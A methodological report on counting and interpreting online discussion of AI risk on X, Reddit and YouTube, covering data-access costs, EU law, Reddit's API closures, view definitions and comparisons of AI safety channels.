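X's search may also leave out some older posts, which would make the latest week look busier than it was. *X search stops showing older posts* (2026) describes searches for a single account's posts in the X app in August 2026. Posts with no likes disappeared from the results once they were seven days old, while older posts with no replies or no reposts still appeared. X has warned on its help pages since at least September 2023 that posts more than a week old may not appear in search because of limits on indexing.

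The test covered only the app, and no one seems to have published a similar one for the API. If the count service has the same gap and, say, 40% of matching posts never get a like, a steady 1,000 posts a week would show up as 600 for every past week and 1,000 for the current one, a false jump of two-thirds. A researcher can check for two cents by counting posts with a common word on a day last month, once normally and once with `min_likes:1`, a term the new index accepts. If the two counts are the same, the posts without likes are missing.

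### Free access under EU law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may give some researchers free access to posts on X. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe its two routes. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers prompt access to data that is already public on them, which is enough for counting public posts. Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. It took full effect only in October 2025, and researchers apply through national regulators.

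To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. They must use the data only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to elections, fundamental rights or public security. They don't have to work for a university or live in the EU.

A simple count of AI risk posts might not meet the last condition, since public worry about AI is not itself a risk created by X. A study of whether fake accounts are distorting the debate on AI policy is more likely to qualify. However, the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, reads the condition broadly. It accepts descriptive research, research on what users post as well as how the platform works, and data from outside the EU where this helps explain a risk within it.

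The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, including €40 million for breaches of Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. Marsh and Seiling reviewed the Commission's reasons after a US congressional committee published the decision. In the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications for data access and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on them. Some applicants waited more than a month for a reply, although X required them to respond to it within two weeks.

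Approved researchers received the equivalent of the Pro tier, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. The Commission also objected to X's limits on how much data researchers could retrieve and to its ban on scraping, or collecting posts automatically from the website. In the Commission's view, eligible researchers may scrape public posts without asking first. X can still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify.

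X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission held responsible, went to court on 16 February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its eight arguments, several of which are about liability and procedure. The company denies that it is the provider of X, and says the Commission was wrong to treat it, Elon Musk and two other companies as a single economic entity. It also complains that it didn't get full access to the file, and that the fine covers a period before it existed.

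The seventh argument against the Commission matters most to researchers. It is that the Commission has added duties about the scope and manner of data access that aren't in the text of Article 40(12). If the court agrees, free access and the right to scrape could be in doubt. A win on liability alone might leave the Commission's reading of Article 40 intact. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

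Meanwhile, the Commission went ahead with enforcement. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers data free of charge and stop using its terms to forbid them from scraping. It has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes. An independent auditor will then assess them, and X must carry out any recommendations in full.

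In its opinion of 15 June, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the proposed changes only partly adequate. It judged the audit measures, and so the whole plan, insufficient to fix the breaches. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X has to take into account, and accepted the plan. The Board's worry about the audit is serious, because the audit is meant to show whether applicants actually get data. An acceptance rate for 2027 would be the simplest test of that. Until there is one, a researcher who only needs counts will probably find it easier to spend $1.53 than to apply.

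### What researchers have measured on X

No one seems to have published long-run counts of AI risk posts on X. Researchers have studied short periods or selected groups of accounts, and neither approach can show whether there is more discussion in late 2026 than in spring 2023. Price is one likely reason, because between the end of the academic programme and the launch of pay-per-use, researchers needed an expensive subscription to get counts that now cost a few dollars or less.

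*Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, the main study of the pause letter debate, used free academic access that the company has since removed. It first searched for specific phrases, such as "Elon Musk AI letter", to find people who had tweeted about the letter. It then collected those people's tweets on broader subjects such as ChatGPT. The study mapped who replied to, mentioned or retweeted whom, and tracked how the tone and vocabulary changed after the letter.

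This keeps the download small and suits a study of how a group of people argued. It can't measure how much total discussion grew, because someone who discussed ChatGPT but never mentioned the letter isn't in the data. The search terms also included "LLM" and "large language model" to find users who knew the technical vocabulary. The data therefore show how engaged and fairly expert users talked to one another in March and April 2023. The code is public, so others could repeat the method today if they paid for the posts.

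In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) collected far more posts, also from insiders. Brooks began with about 50 accounts he considered serious voices on AI and used data on who follows whom to find others with high standing in the same network. A language model read up to 1,000 tweets from each account to check that it focused on AI. Brooks removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then collected about 400,000 tweets from the top 740 or so. At X's current price, those tweets would cost about $2,000.

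A language model summarised each account's views, and Brooks used the summaries to sort the accounts into five worldviews:

- The "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" expects powerful AI within five to ten years and sees its catastrophic risks as problems that good engineering and institutions can solve.
- The "High P(doom)ers" think superintelligence would kill everyone by default and want an international halt.
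- The "Frontier Capability Maximizers" want to scale up AI quickly and deal with safety along the way.
- The "Open Source Democratizers" worry most about a few companies controlling AI, and want models released openly.
- The "Paradigm Skeptics" doubt that current methods lead to general intelligence and care more about present harms.

The groups are a useful guide to how AI insiders disagree. They also matter for counting, because a query for "extinction" will pick up posts from at least two camps that take the risk seriously and from others arguing against them. Brooks and Dupuis don't say how many accounts are in each group, and they don't report checking the sorting by hand. They also assign each account one worldview for the whole period, so someone who changed their mind in 2024 appears to have held the same position throughout. A second part of the project uses different data to study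 Bluesky and Truth Social.

The 400,000 tweets can't serve as a time series. Brooks collected each account's most recent tweets, up to 1,000, going back no further than March 2023. Someone who tweets ten times a day reaches that limit in 100 days, so the data includes nothing they wrote before the summer of 2025, while it can include tweets from March 2023 onwards for someone who tweets once a day. The number of tweets per month therefore rises towards the end of the period even if everyone posts at a constant rate.

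The list of accounts could still be a good starting point for one. X's query language can restrict a count to named accounts. About 35 names fit in a query alongside a short list of risk terms, so covering 740 accounts would take around 22 queries. Daily counts from March 2023 to November 2026 need 45 requests per query, so the whole series would cost about $10. It would show whether the same insiders post about AI risk more often than they used to. But Brooks chose the accounts for their standing in 2025. People who became prominent recently may have posted little in 2023, so some of any rise would come from how the accounts were chosen.

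### Views and the reach of Coxon's thread

X records a view each time it shows a post to a signed-in user, whether in the main feed, in search results or on someone's profile. The author's own views can count too. The figure has a more accurate name in the API, `impression_count`. X added it on 5 January 2023, five weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so a time series of view counts probably can't cover that release.

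Post counts and view counts can differ greatly. Coxon's resignation thread has seven posts, so it adds at most seven to any post count, but Axios put it at over 100 million views on 10 September 2026. Three days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gave 169 million. The total was clearly still rising, so a view count without a date and time is hard to compare with other figures.

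The two figures may not measure quite the same thing either, since Axios refers to the post and paddo to the thread. If 169 million is the total for all seven posts, each person who read to the end contributed at least seven views. In the extreme case where everyone did, the thread was read about 24 million times. If it covers only the first post, many more people saw the opening, but there is no way to tell how many kept reading.

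According to paddo, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as the one in which Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, announced his resignation in 2024. That would put Leike's at about 6 million. The gap is so large that Coxon's thread almost certainly reached far more people, but it doesn't mean that interest in AI risk grew 28-fold. X's ranking system shows a post to more people if it does well early, so a moderate difference in interest can become a very large difference in views. Views per post also change over time, as the earlier study of random and retweeted X accounts found.

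Measuring the total reach of AI risk posts would mean retrieving every post, since the count service doesn't return views. A researcher can approximate the total more cheaply by using `min_likes:100` to retrieve only popular posts, because most views go to a small number of posts, and those usually have many likes. If 2,000 of 100,000 matching posts pass that threshold, retrieving them costs $10 and probably captures most of the views. The researcher should collect each post at the same age, for example seven days after publication, so that older posts don't show more views just because they have been up longer.

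## Counting posts on Reddit as public access ends

Counting posts on X became cheap in 2026, but counting posts on Reddit is getting harder. Until 2023, anyone could download for free nearly every public Reddit post and comment made since the site opened in 2005. Reddit plans to close what is left of its public API in March 2027. Researchers will then need a place in Reddit's research programme, a written agreement with the company or an archive that Reddit hasn't authorised.

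### How researchers counted posts until 2023

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, such as r/singularity and r/ChatGPT, each run by volunteer moderators. Users submit posts, which others vote and comment on. The official API was free, but it listed only about the latest 1,000 posts in each subreddit, which might cover just a few days in a busy one.

Researchers who needed older posts usually used Pushshift, an outside archive run by Jason Baumgartner. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, a collection of Reddit comments he compiled dates to July 2015. Pushshift copied new posts and comments through the API soon after they appeared. People could search the copy by word, date and subreddit, or download it in monthly files.

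The monthly files contained nearly everything, so they gave researchers the total number of posts, which X has never made easy to get. Researchers could also run a new list of search terms over every past year. *Studying Reddit* (Proferes, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found 727 manuscripts from 2010 to 2020 that used Reddit data, and the number grew over the decade.

Pushshift saved posts soon after they appeared, so its copy kept many that their authors or moderators later removed, and it often recorded vote scores before most people had voted.

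### The closures

On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge large users of its data. Gordon (2023) reported in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* that the rules would take effect on 19 June, and that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had promised researchers free access. About two weeks after the announcement, Reddit cut off Pushshift's access. The service later returned for moderators only, and Pushshift now checks each approved applicant's moderator username. In August 2024 House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Reddit that the changes had limited researchers' access despite Huffman's promise.

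Moderators protested against the fees by closing their communities. Fortune (2023) reported that nearly 9,000 subreddits closed in the week of 12 June 2023. They did this by switching to private mode, according to *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024), a dataset of the protest notices. The blackout began 13 days after the statement on extinction risk from AI, so a weekly count of posts would drop sharply in mid-June even if interest in the subject had not changed. Dividing by all posts on Reddit removes only part of this error, because the subreddits that discuss AI may have closed at a different rate from the rest.

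Reddit's next restrictions targeted automated copying. In 2024 it announced an update to its robots.txt file, which sets out how outside programs may crawl the site, and said it would continue to slow or block unknown crawlers. It named researchers and the Internet Archive as good-faith actors. In August 2025 it stopped people from saving Reddit pages to the Internet Archive, saying that AI companies were scraping the saved copies. By April 2026 Reddit required explicit approval before anyone used its API.

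Programs had still been able to use an unofficial route throughout. Adding ".json" to the address of any Reddit page returned its contents as structured data, as Willison (2021) described in *Scraping Reddit via their JSON API*. On 28 May 2026 Reddit announced that it would end this access for programs that weren't logged in, and within days the requests began to fail. A badly written collection program can treat a refused request as an empty page. A chart of the results would then show AI risk discussion falling to zero in June 2026.

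On 30 September 2026, Reddit set out the final steps in ending public access. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) gives the full timetable, which includes the end of RSS feeds. These feeds list a page's newest items, and a program can check them without logging in. A researcher could use them to keep a running count of new posts in a subreddit. Reddit told people who used the feeds outside communities they moderate that there was no replacement.

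| Date | What Reddit closes | Effect on counting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Pushshift, except to moderators | Researchers lose the main source of complete monthly files |
| 19 June 2023 | Free API use for large customers | Heavy collection needs a paid agreement |
| By April 2026 | API use without approval | New projects have to wait for a decision |
| From 28 May 2026 | Logged-out .json pages | Programs that read them stop working |
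| 31 October 2026 | New requests for public API access | Only existing users can continue |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds | Running counts based on feeds stop |
| 12 January 2027 | API access for apps and users that haven't registered or responded to Reddit | Unregistered projects start to lose access |
| March 2027 | All remaining public API access | Projects need a written agreement or another route |

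The timetable is stricter than the plan Reddit announced eight weeks earlier. In August, the company said it would continue to support limited public API access.

### Reddit's reasons and the replies

Reddit's main argument is that AI companies take its users' conversations without paying. Huffman said so in 2023, and Reddit gave large-scale scraping as its reason for ending RSS. On 29 October 2026 the company also announced a move to a site that people mostly use while logged in. Huffman said the move was meant to improve the experience for users, increase advertising income and reduce scraping (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

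Some critics accept the complaint about AI companies but object to the remedy. In 2023 Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Expert Alert*, agreed that some companies exploit Reddit's data, but argued that researchers, students and people who build moderation tools should keep free and easy access. Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who asked why Reddit didn't tighten its existing rate limits instead of removing RSS. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds two of Huffman's three aims believable but thinks the underlying motive is shareholders' demand for money.

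Reddit's financial results give this last view some support, though data sales are still a small share of revenue. Advertising made up 94.7% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Everything else, including data licences, brought in $48 million, up 35% from a year earlier. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for access, and free copies of the same posts would weaken Reddit's position in negotiating the next contract.

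The scraping argument is fairly convincing for .json pages and RSS, because anonymous programs could use both. It is weaker for the API, because Reddit already knows who the approved users are and what they are doing, and can revoke their access if they break the rules.

### What March 2027 means for academics

Rijo lists academic researchers among the people who will lose public access and says only partners with written agreements are exempt. Approval to use the public API probably doesn't count as a written agreement. Reddit doesn't appear to have said publicly what happens to academics it has already approved, so they should ask it for a written answer.

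Academics who collect posts through the public API should register before 12 January, though this will probably keep their projects going only until March. Reddit hasn't given an exact date, so it would be sensible to finish any large collection by the end of February. Reddit's research programme uses a separate system, and Reddit doesn't seem to have announced an end date for it. Anyone without access today has missed the deadline for the public API and can only apply to the programme or negotiate an agreement.

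The closure also threatens the newest research tools. In July 2026, Baker and Kadiyala published *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* and released software that records posts as they appear and checks them again later. They knew of no other general-purpose tool that did this in real time within Reddit's rules. The software runs on the official API, so it will probably stop working in March unless Reddit makes an exception.

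Reddit wants developers to move their apps to its own platform, Devvit. *Reddit is killing RSS feeds on 13 November, blaming AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move by the end of September, and that Reddit is paying $1,000 for each eligible one that completes the move. Devvit suits moderation tools better than research because moderators install its apps in their own communities. A researcher might persuade the moderators of a few AI subreddits to install an app that counts posts, but probably couldn't use one to count posts across the site.

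Reddit also limits what approved researchers can do with the data. Under its *Responsible Builder Policy*, they can't keep copies longer than the immediate project strictly needs, and they must rerun their queries on the latest data export so that deleted posts drop out. They can't infer sensitive characteristics such as a user's political affiliation, so they can't check whether liberals or conservatives write most of the AI risk posts. Reddit also forbids using its data to train machine learning models without written approval. This rule may cover even a small classifier trained on 1,500 hand-labelled posts.

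Rerunning queries protects users, but it can create a false upward trend. Suppose people write 1,000 AI risk posts every month, and 1% of the surviving posts disappear each month. A researcher who collects the whole series today would find about 696 posts from three years ago and 1,000 from the latest month, an apparent rise of 44%. To avoid this, the researcher can count each month's posts after the same delay, such as 30 days after the month ends, and save the totals. The totals contain no posts, so keeping them is much less likely to break the retention rule.

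### The research programme, archives and licences

Reddit's research programme, Reddit for Researchers, is the official substitute for open access. Reddit is building it with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes plans that include secure environments where researchers run their computations.

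The programme is for non-commercial academic research, and the researcher section of Reddit's policy mentions only programme participants and people affiliated with an accredited university. Journalists, campaigners and independent analysts produce many of the claims about AI risk discussion, but they probably don't qualify and may need a university partner.

Neither Reddit's policy nor OpenMined's announcements list what participants can export from the system. In secure environments like this, researchers usually submit code to run where the data is held and can export only results that pass a privacy check. Monthly counts should pass easily, but copies of the posts probably wouldn't, so other people couldn't check how the researcher had labelled them.

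The programme is also small. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* says the test version has "dozens of researchers", working on subjects such as political discourse and AI-generated content. Bruns (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, records that Ari Stillman told a conference in October 2025 that the programme had failed to materialise. Both descriptions may be fair, since the test version exists but can't replace a source that hundreds of studies relied on.

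Many researchers use volunteer archives instead. After Reddit cut off Pushshift, people kept sharing its old files and collecting new posts. Baker and Kadiyala judge that legal disputes and policy changes have "practically" ended research use of these services. That may be a little too strong, since Zhu's complete monthly totals for r/teenagers, described earlier, run to July 2026. Still, a series that depends on volunteers can stop without notice, and small gaps in collection look like falls in discussion.

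The legal position of these archives is unsettled. Reddit prohibits scraping without permission and doesn't let apps store posts that users have deleted. Someone who has already downloaded a monthly file won't know which posts to remove. Reddit has taken companies to court, though not academics. In October 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, accusing them of getting round security measures to reach copyrighted content. Reddit was still defending its claims in April 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity*). A win for Reddit would increase the legal risk for archives collected by getting past its blocks. It would matter less for older Pushshift files, which came through an API that was open at the time.

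Stillman argued that platforms write overreaching terms to frustrate critical research, and that this may justify ignoring the terms while still respecting the people studied. A university's lawyers may not accept that argument. Users also have reason to be wary of researchers, because some covertly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview in an experiment covered in a later section. Keeping only daily totals, without usernames or text, would address most of the ethical concerns about counting, but it wouldn't settle whether the researcher was allowed to use the archive.

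EU law probably doesn't offer a way around this. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only very large platforms, and Reddit wasn't designated as one when the House Democrats wrote their letter in August 2024.

A researcher with a budget can ask a licensed company for counts. Social listening firms, which track mentions of brands and topics for clients, also need an agreement with Reddit to keep their access. Before buying, a researcher should ask whether the firm's agreement runs past March 2027, whether it receives all posts or a sample, and whether it can supply the total number of posts as a denominator. Reddit doesn't publish licence prices. Free search-engine results are a poor substitute, as the later section on joining series explains.

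### What the numbers on Reddit measure

A subreddit's subscriber total is a poor guide to how many people are discussing AI risk. Someone who joined in 2023 and hasn't visited since still counts as a subscriber, so the total can keep growing while discussion declines. The number of distinct accounts that posted or commented in a month is a much better measure.

Daily users aren't a good measure of writers either, because people need an account to comment. Nearly 59% of daily users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*. The Next Web (2026) put Reddit's daily audience at 130 million in August, so only about 53 million of those people could have written anything that day. Reddit has also warned that, for reasons unrelated to AI, daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage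 in the last quarter of 2026 because search engines are sending fewer visitors.

Votes are also easy to misread, since Reddit shows a post's net score, meaning upvotes minus downvotes. A post with 510 upvotes and 490 downvotes has a score of 20, the same as a post with 20 upvotes and none against. The API also gives the fraction of votes that are upvotes, which makes it possible to estimate the total:

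total votes = score ÷ (2 × upvote fraction − 1)

For the first post this gives 20 ÷ (2 × 0.51 − 1) = 1,000 votes. The estimate is rough for divisive posts, because Reddit rounds the fraction to two decimal places. A displayed 0.51 could be anything from 0.505 to 0.515, which puts the total between about 670 and 2,000 votes. Reddit also alters displayed scores slightly to confuse vote manipulators. Comments have a score but no upvote fraction, so this method doesn't work for them.

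Moderators also affect the count. After a major event, they often close duplicate threads and send everyone to a single one. For example, if 300 people each posted about a resignation and moderators removed 299 of the posts, a count of surviving posts would record only one, even if 5,000 people commented on it. Researchers should therefore count comments as well as posts, and should collect comments by thread rather than by keyword, since a comment like "he's right" contains no AI risk terms.

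Communities automate some of this removal with Automod, a tool that removes or filters posts. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses large language models to judge whether posts break a community's rules and will eventually take over this work from Automod, The Next Web reported. If Rules Hub removes more or fewer posts about AI than Automod did, the count will change even if people write as many as before. A researcher can detect this by saving posts when they appear and checking a week later how many are left.

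Users can also now hide their post and comment histories, which makes it harder to tell whether a sudden wave of AI risk posts comes from regular participants or from accounts that have never discussed the subject before.

### Chosen subreddits or the whole site

Researchers can count AI risk posts in a fixed list of subreddits or across all of Reddit, and the two methods can show very different growth. Suppose that in an ordinary month people write 800 AI risk posts in ten AI subreddits and 200 elsewhere. The next month, a researcher resigns from a leading lab, and the story spreads to r/news, r/technology and dozens of local communities. People write 1,000 AI risk posts in the ten AI subreddits that month and 2,000 elsewhere. The count from the fixed list rises by 25%, while the count for the whole site triples.

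The fixed list comes closer to measuring how much interested people talk among themselves. If they move to a new subreddit outside the list, the count falls even though they are still talking. Adding the new subreddit afterwards can create a false rise, because a list of today's popular subreddits leaves out those that were busy in 2020 and have since died. The X accounts that Brooks and Dupuis chose in 2025 can create a false rise in the same way.

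Site-wide searches depend more on keywords than counts within a single subreddit do. In r/ControlProblem, a subreddit about keeping advanced AI under control, a post titled "How long do we have?" is probably about AI risk. A researcher reading the whole subreddit would count it, but a keyword search of Reddit would miss it. The site-wide search also reaches communities where "alignment" refers to car wheels, so a smaller share of its results is about AI risk.

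Technical limits make site-wide counts harder still. Tools built on the official API often return only the newest results. Social Media Lab's *Communalytic Can Now Collect Historical Reddit Data* lists a limit of 200 recent posts per subreddit for student accounts and 900 for paying ones. If matching posts rise from 900 to 3,000, a paying account still gets 900. A series that stays at exactly the same round number for several months has probably hit such a limit.

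A researcher who still has access should count posts both across the whole site and in a list of subreddits fixed in advance, and plot the two counts separately. If only the site-wide count rises, the subject has probably spread beyond its usual audience, which campaigners often want to know.

### What the Reddit studies found

No one seems to have published a long monthly count of AI risk posts for the whole of Reddit. Existing studies show how the topics of AI discussion have changed and how people in different occupations react to AI.

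Of these studies, Yang, Han and Diesner's (2025) *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* covers the longest period, following 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023. It uses topic clustering, then sorts the topics by how they changed over time. It classes self-driving cars as vanishing, the metaverse as ephemeral, workplace replacement as emerging, and "Civilization and AI" as resurgent, meaning it had faded and come back. "Civilization and AI" is probably the closest of these topics to AI risk.

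They also measured how widely each topic spread, how deep the reply chains went and how controversial the comments were. Most emerging and resurgent topics scored higher on at least one of these measures, while vanishing and ephemeral topics did not score higher on any. So the return of "Civilization and AI" probably involved real argument as well as more posts. But the data stop in early 2023, so they cover little or none of the debate about the pause letter and the extinction statement.

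*AI as a threat?* (2025) uses data from 2009 to 2024 from 72 subreddits for particular occupations, from actuaries to firefighters, rather than from AI communities. Many people there worried about losing their jobs, but they also increasingly described using AI at work. People in occupations that rely heavily on mathematics and problem-solving expressed less concern about being replaced, and people in occupations that rely on teaching and selling talked more about uses for AI.

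The study also uses a method called synthetic control to test whether ChatGPT's release changed these views. The method compares the group affected by an event with a weighted mix of less affected groups that followed the same path beforehand. Any gap that opens after the event is the estimated effect. But ChatGPT reached every occupation at once, so if firefighters in the comparison mix also began worrying about AI, the method would understate the effect on the more affected occupations. The study is about jobs, so it isn't evidence on fear of extinction, but its design would suit AI risk well. Occupational subreddits contain people who didn't go to Reddit to talk about AI, so a rise in concern there would be a better sign that concern is spreading than a rise in r/singularity.

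For a smaller analysis in early 2026, the author searched all subreddits using 40 terms, collected 7,178 posts from 29 January to 1 March, and kept 6,374 after removing off-topic communities by hand. Software grouped these by meaning into 23 interpretable clusters, on subjects including jobs, regulation, trust in AI labs, synthetic content and technical safety. The largest held about 10% of the posts. A sentiment classifier rated clusters about immediate disruption, such as job replacement, AI-generated spam and broken trust in particular labs, as the most negative. The author concluded that Reddit users' most salient concerns are near-term and not primarily existential.

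The search terms may have produced much of that result. The author's examples are "AI safety", "AI alignment", "EU AI Act", "red teaming LLM" and "AI replace jobs". Only the last names a harm in ordinary language, so it retrieves posts by people who are upset about that harm. "AI alignment" mostly retrieves posts by people who know the field's vocabulary and often write about it calmly. A fair counterpart to "AI replace jobs" would be something like "AI kill everyone", and none of the five resembles that.

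The number of terms on each subject also affects the size of its cluster. The 40 terms returned about 180 posts each on average, and the largest cluster had roughly 640. Three or four productive terms about jobs would be enough to create a cluster of that size, however common the subject is on Reddit as a whole.

The author's list of subjects doesn't include extinction or loss of control, either. Posts about them may be spread across the clusters on technical safety and the philosophy of AI, where calmer posts would make the average tone less negative. In that case, extinction couldn't have been the most negative cluster, even if every post about it was despairing. Sentiment scores also measure tone, not how worried the writer is.

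The analysis makes it plausible that Reddit posts about lost jobs and spam sound angrier than posts about regulation. But the clusters can't show that Reddit users worry less about extinction than about their jobs, and the data end six months before Coxon's resignation.

A better test would use the same number of plainly worded terms for each harm, take random samples of the same number of posts for each harm, and have people label whether the writer treats the danger as serious. Researchers would need to finish the site-wide searches before March 2027 unless Reddit agrees to provide the data.

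## YouTube views, watch time and comments

Anyone can look up a public YouTube video's current view, like and comment counts for free. It is much harder to find all the videos about AI risk or to learn when people watched them. YouTube changed its definition of a view two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, so part of any rise in views that month probably comes from the new definition.

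### What the API returns

Given a video's ID, YouTube's API returns its title, description, upload date and length, along with its current totals of views, likes and comments. It can also list a channel's uploads and return the text of comments. It doesn't return watch time for other people's videos, and YouTube made dislike counts private in December 2021.

YouTube gives each project 100 search calls a day and 10,000 units a day for most other calls. Looking up a video or a page of comments uses one unit, which leaves ample room to follow a few hundred channels. The search allowance runs out much faster because each page of 50 results counts as a call. A search returns at most 500 videos, so ten full searches use all 100 calls.

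The search results are also unreliable. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) ran identical searches every five days for 12 weeks on six subjects, including Brexit and the Higgs boson. The searches covered fixed periods in the past, so the results should hardly have changed. By the end, as few as 46% of the videos in a new collection had also been in the first. Deleted videos can't explain this, because videos missing from earlier collections turned up in later ones.

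Researchers also can't infer how many videos exist from the number of search results. The searches returned an average of 503 videos about the 2014 World Cup and 507 about the Higgs boson, although YouTube's estimates of the number of matching videos averaged about 998,000 and 40,000, respectively. Efstratiou suspects that the API returns a roughly fixed number of videos per subject and spreads them over time according to interest. If so, separate searches for AI risk videos from March and September could each return about 500, even if people uploaded ten times as many in September.

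Lookups by ID gave consistent results, so it is safer to start from a list of channels, retrieve all their uploads and pick out the videos about AI risk.

### View counts have no history

The API gives a video's total views to date but not when they occurred. Suppose a video from March 2023 got 100,000 views that month and another 900,000 in September 2026, after a resignation renewed interest in it. A chart that plots today's totals by upload date would show a million views in March 2023 and none in September 2026. It would also tend to make recent months look less active, because new videos have had less time to collect views.

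To build a time series, a researcher has to record the totals at regular intervals and subtract each total from the next. A video with 400,000 views on 1 October and 430,000 on 8 October gained 30,000 views that week. The API doesn't provide past totals, so if nobody recorded them, often the only way to get earlier figures is to ask the channel owner to export daily views from YouTube Analytics.

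YouTube's rules make it difficult to keep such a record. Its *Developer Policies* forbid storing public statistics for more than 30 days without the channel owner's authorisation. They also forbid combining data from different owners' channels and using the data to calculate new metrics. In 2026 YouTube added an exception for approved analytics services, which may calculate some metrics of their own and keep view counts for up to 36 months. YouTube said developers could apply from 1 June, so the exception comes too late for studies of the 2023 debates.

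YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions* allow researchers at accredited, non-profit universities to get a larger quota and publish metrics they calculate themselves. They must refresh their data every 30 days until they need to freeze it for a final analysis, and they can't share it with others. It isn't clear whether they can keep weekly view totals for several years, so they should ask YouTube before starting.

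### What counts as a view

Before 31 March 2025, YouTube counted a view of a Short, its short-form video format, only after someone had watched for a certain number of seconds. Since then, it has counted a view each time a Short starts to play or replay. On 24 August 2026, it also began counting views of long videos and live streams from the first frame. A long video now gets a view if it starts playing by itself on the home page or because someone rests the pointer on it.

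YouTube (2026) calls the old measure an "engaged view", which requires the viewer to click or watch past the first few seconds. Channel owners can still see engaged views, but the public total follows the new rule. For a video posted before the change, that total now includes views counted under both rules.

PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) reports that YouTube never published the old thresholds for long videos and announced no recalculation of past totals. Outsiders therefore can't work out how large the jump in views should be. PPC Land also found a help page that equates engaged views with ordinary views for long videos, which would leave even channel owners without the old measure. YouTube's later explanation defines engaged views for every format, so the help page was probably out of date.

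Likes offer a rough check on whether a change in views reflects a change in audience or in how YouTube counts views. If a channel's monthly views rise from 1 million to 1.5 million while its likes stay at 40,000, the new definition is a more likely cause than a larger audience. The same check helps with an unexplained fall in views in August 2025. Geerling reports in *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* that views of new long videos dropped sharply on his channels and those of many other creators, while his likes held steady. This suggests that people were still watching but YouTube was counting fewer views.

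### Comparing AI safety channels by viewer minutes

A ten-second clip and a two-hour interview each get one view when someone plays them. To compare channels that make such different things, Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how long people spent watching:

viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched

They used creators' own figures where they could get them. Where they couldn't, they assumed people watched 33% of a video on average, based on conversations with creators.

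William Kiely, a commenter on the post, applied the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or about 4.56 million viewer minutes. The result depends heavily on the assumed share. Michaël Trazzi, who runs one of the channels in the comparison, said people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. With those shares, the film's total would be about 5.5 million or 1.6 million minutes.

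Abramovitch and Austin then multiplied viewer minutes by three weights that they judged themselves:

- Audience is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for viewers with more influence or resources.
- Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, with the average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber, set at 1.
- Message runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video's message matches the one the person doing the rating most wants to spread.

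Finally, they divided the adjusted minutes by cost, counting the value of unpaid time and subtracting any revenue. The best results came from AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which earn money from their videos, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Another commenter, Michael Dickens, recalculated the ranking without the judged weights. The table gives his figures for views per dollar, along with viewer minutes per dollar calculated from his published averages. The viewer-minute figures are scaled so that the average of the ten entries is 1.0.

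| Channel | Viewer minutes per dollar, relative to average | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 2.5 | 36 |
| AI Species | 2.4 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 1.7 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 1.2 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 1.0 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi) | 0.4 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 0.2 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 0.2 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 0.1 | 217 |

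The leading channels do well with or without the judged weights. Rational Animations ranked eighth either way, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million. The weights matter most for Miles and Trazzi. Before weighting, Cognitive Revolution had about seven times as many viewer minutes per dollar as Miles. Applying their combined weights, 2.4 for Cognitive Revolution and 12 for Miles, cuts that lead to about 1.5 times. Raising Miles's weight to 18 would make the two equal.

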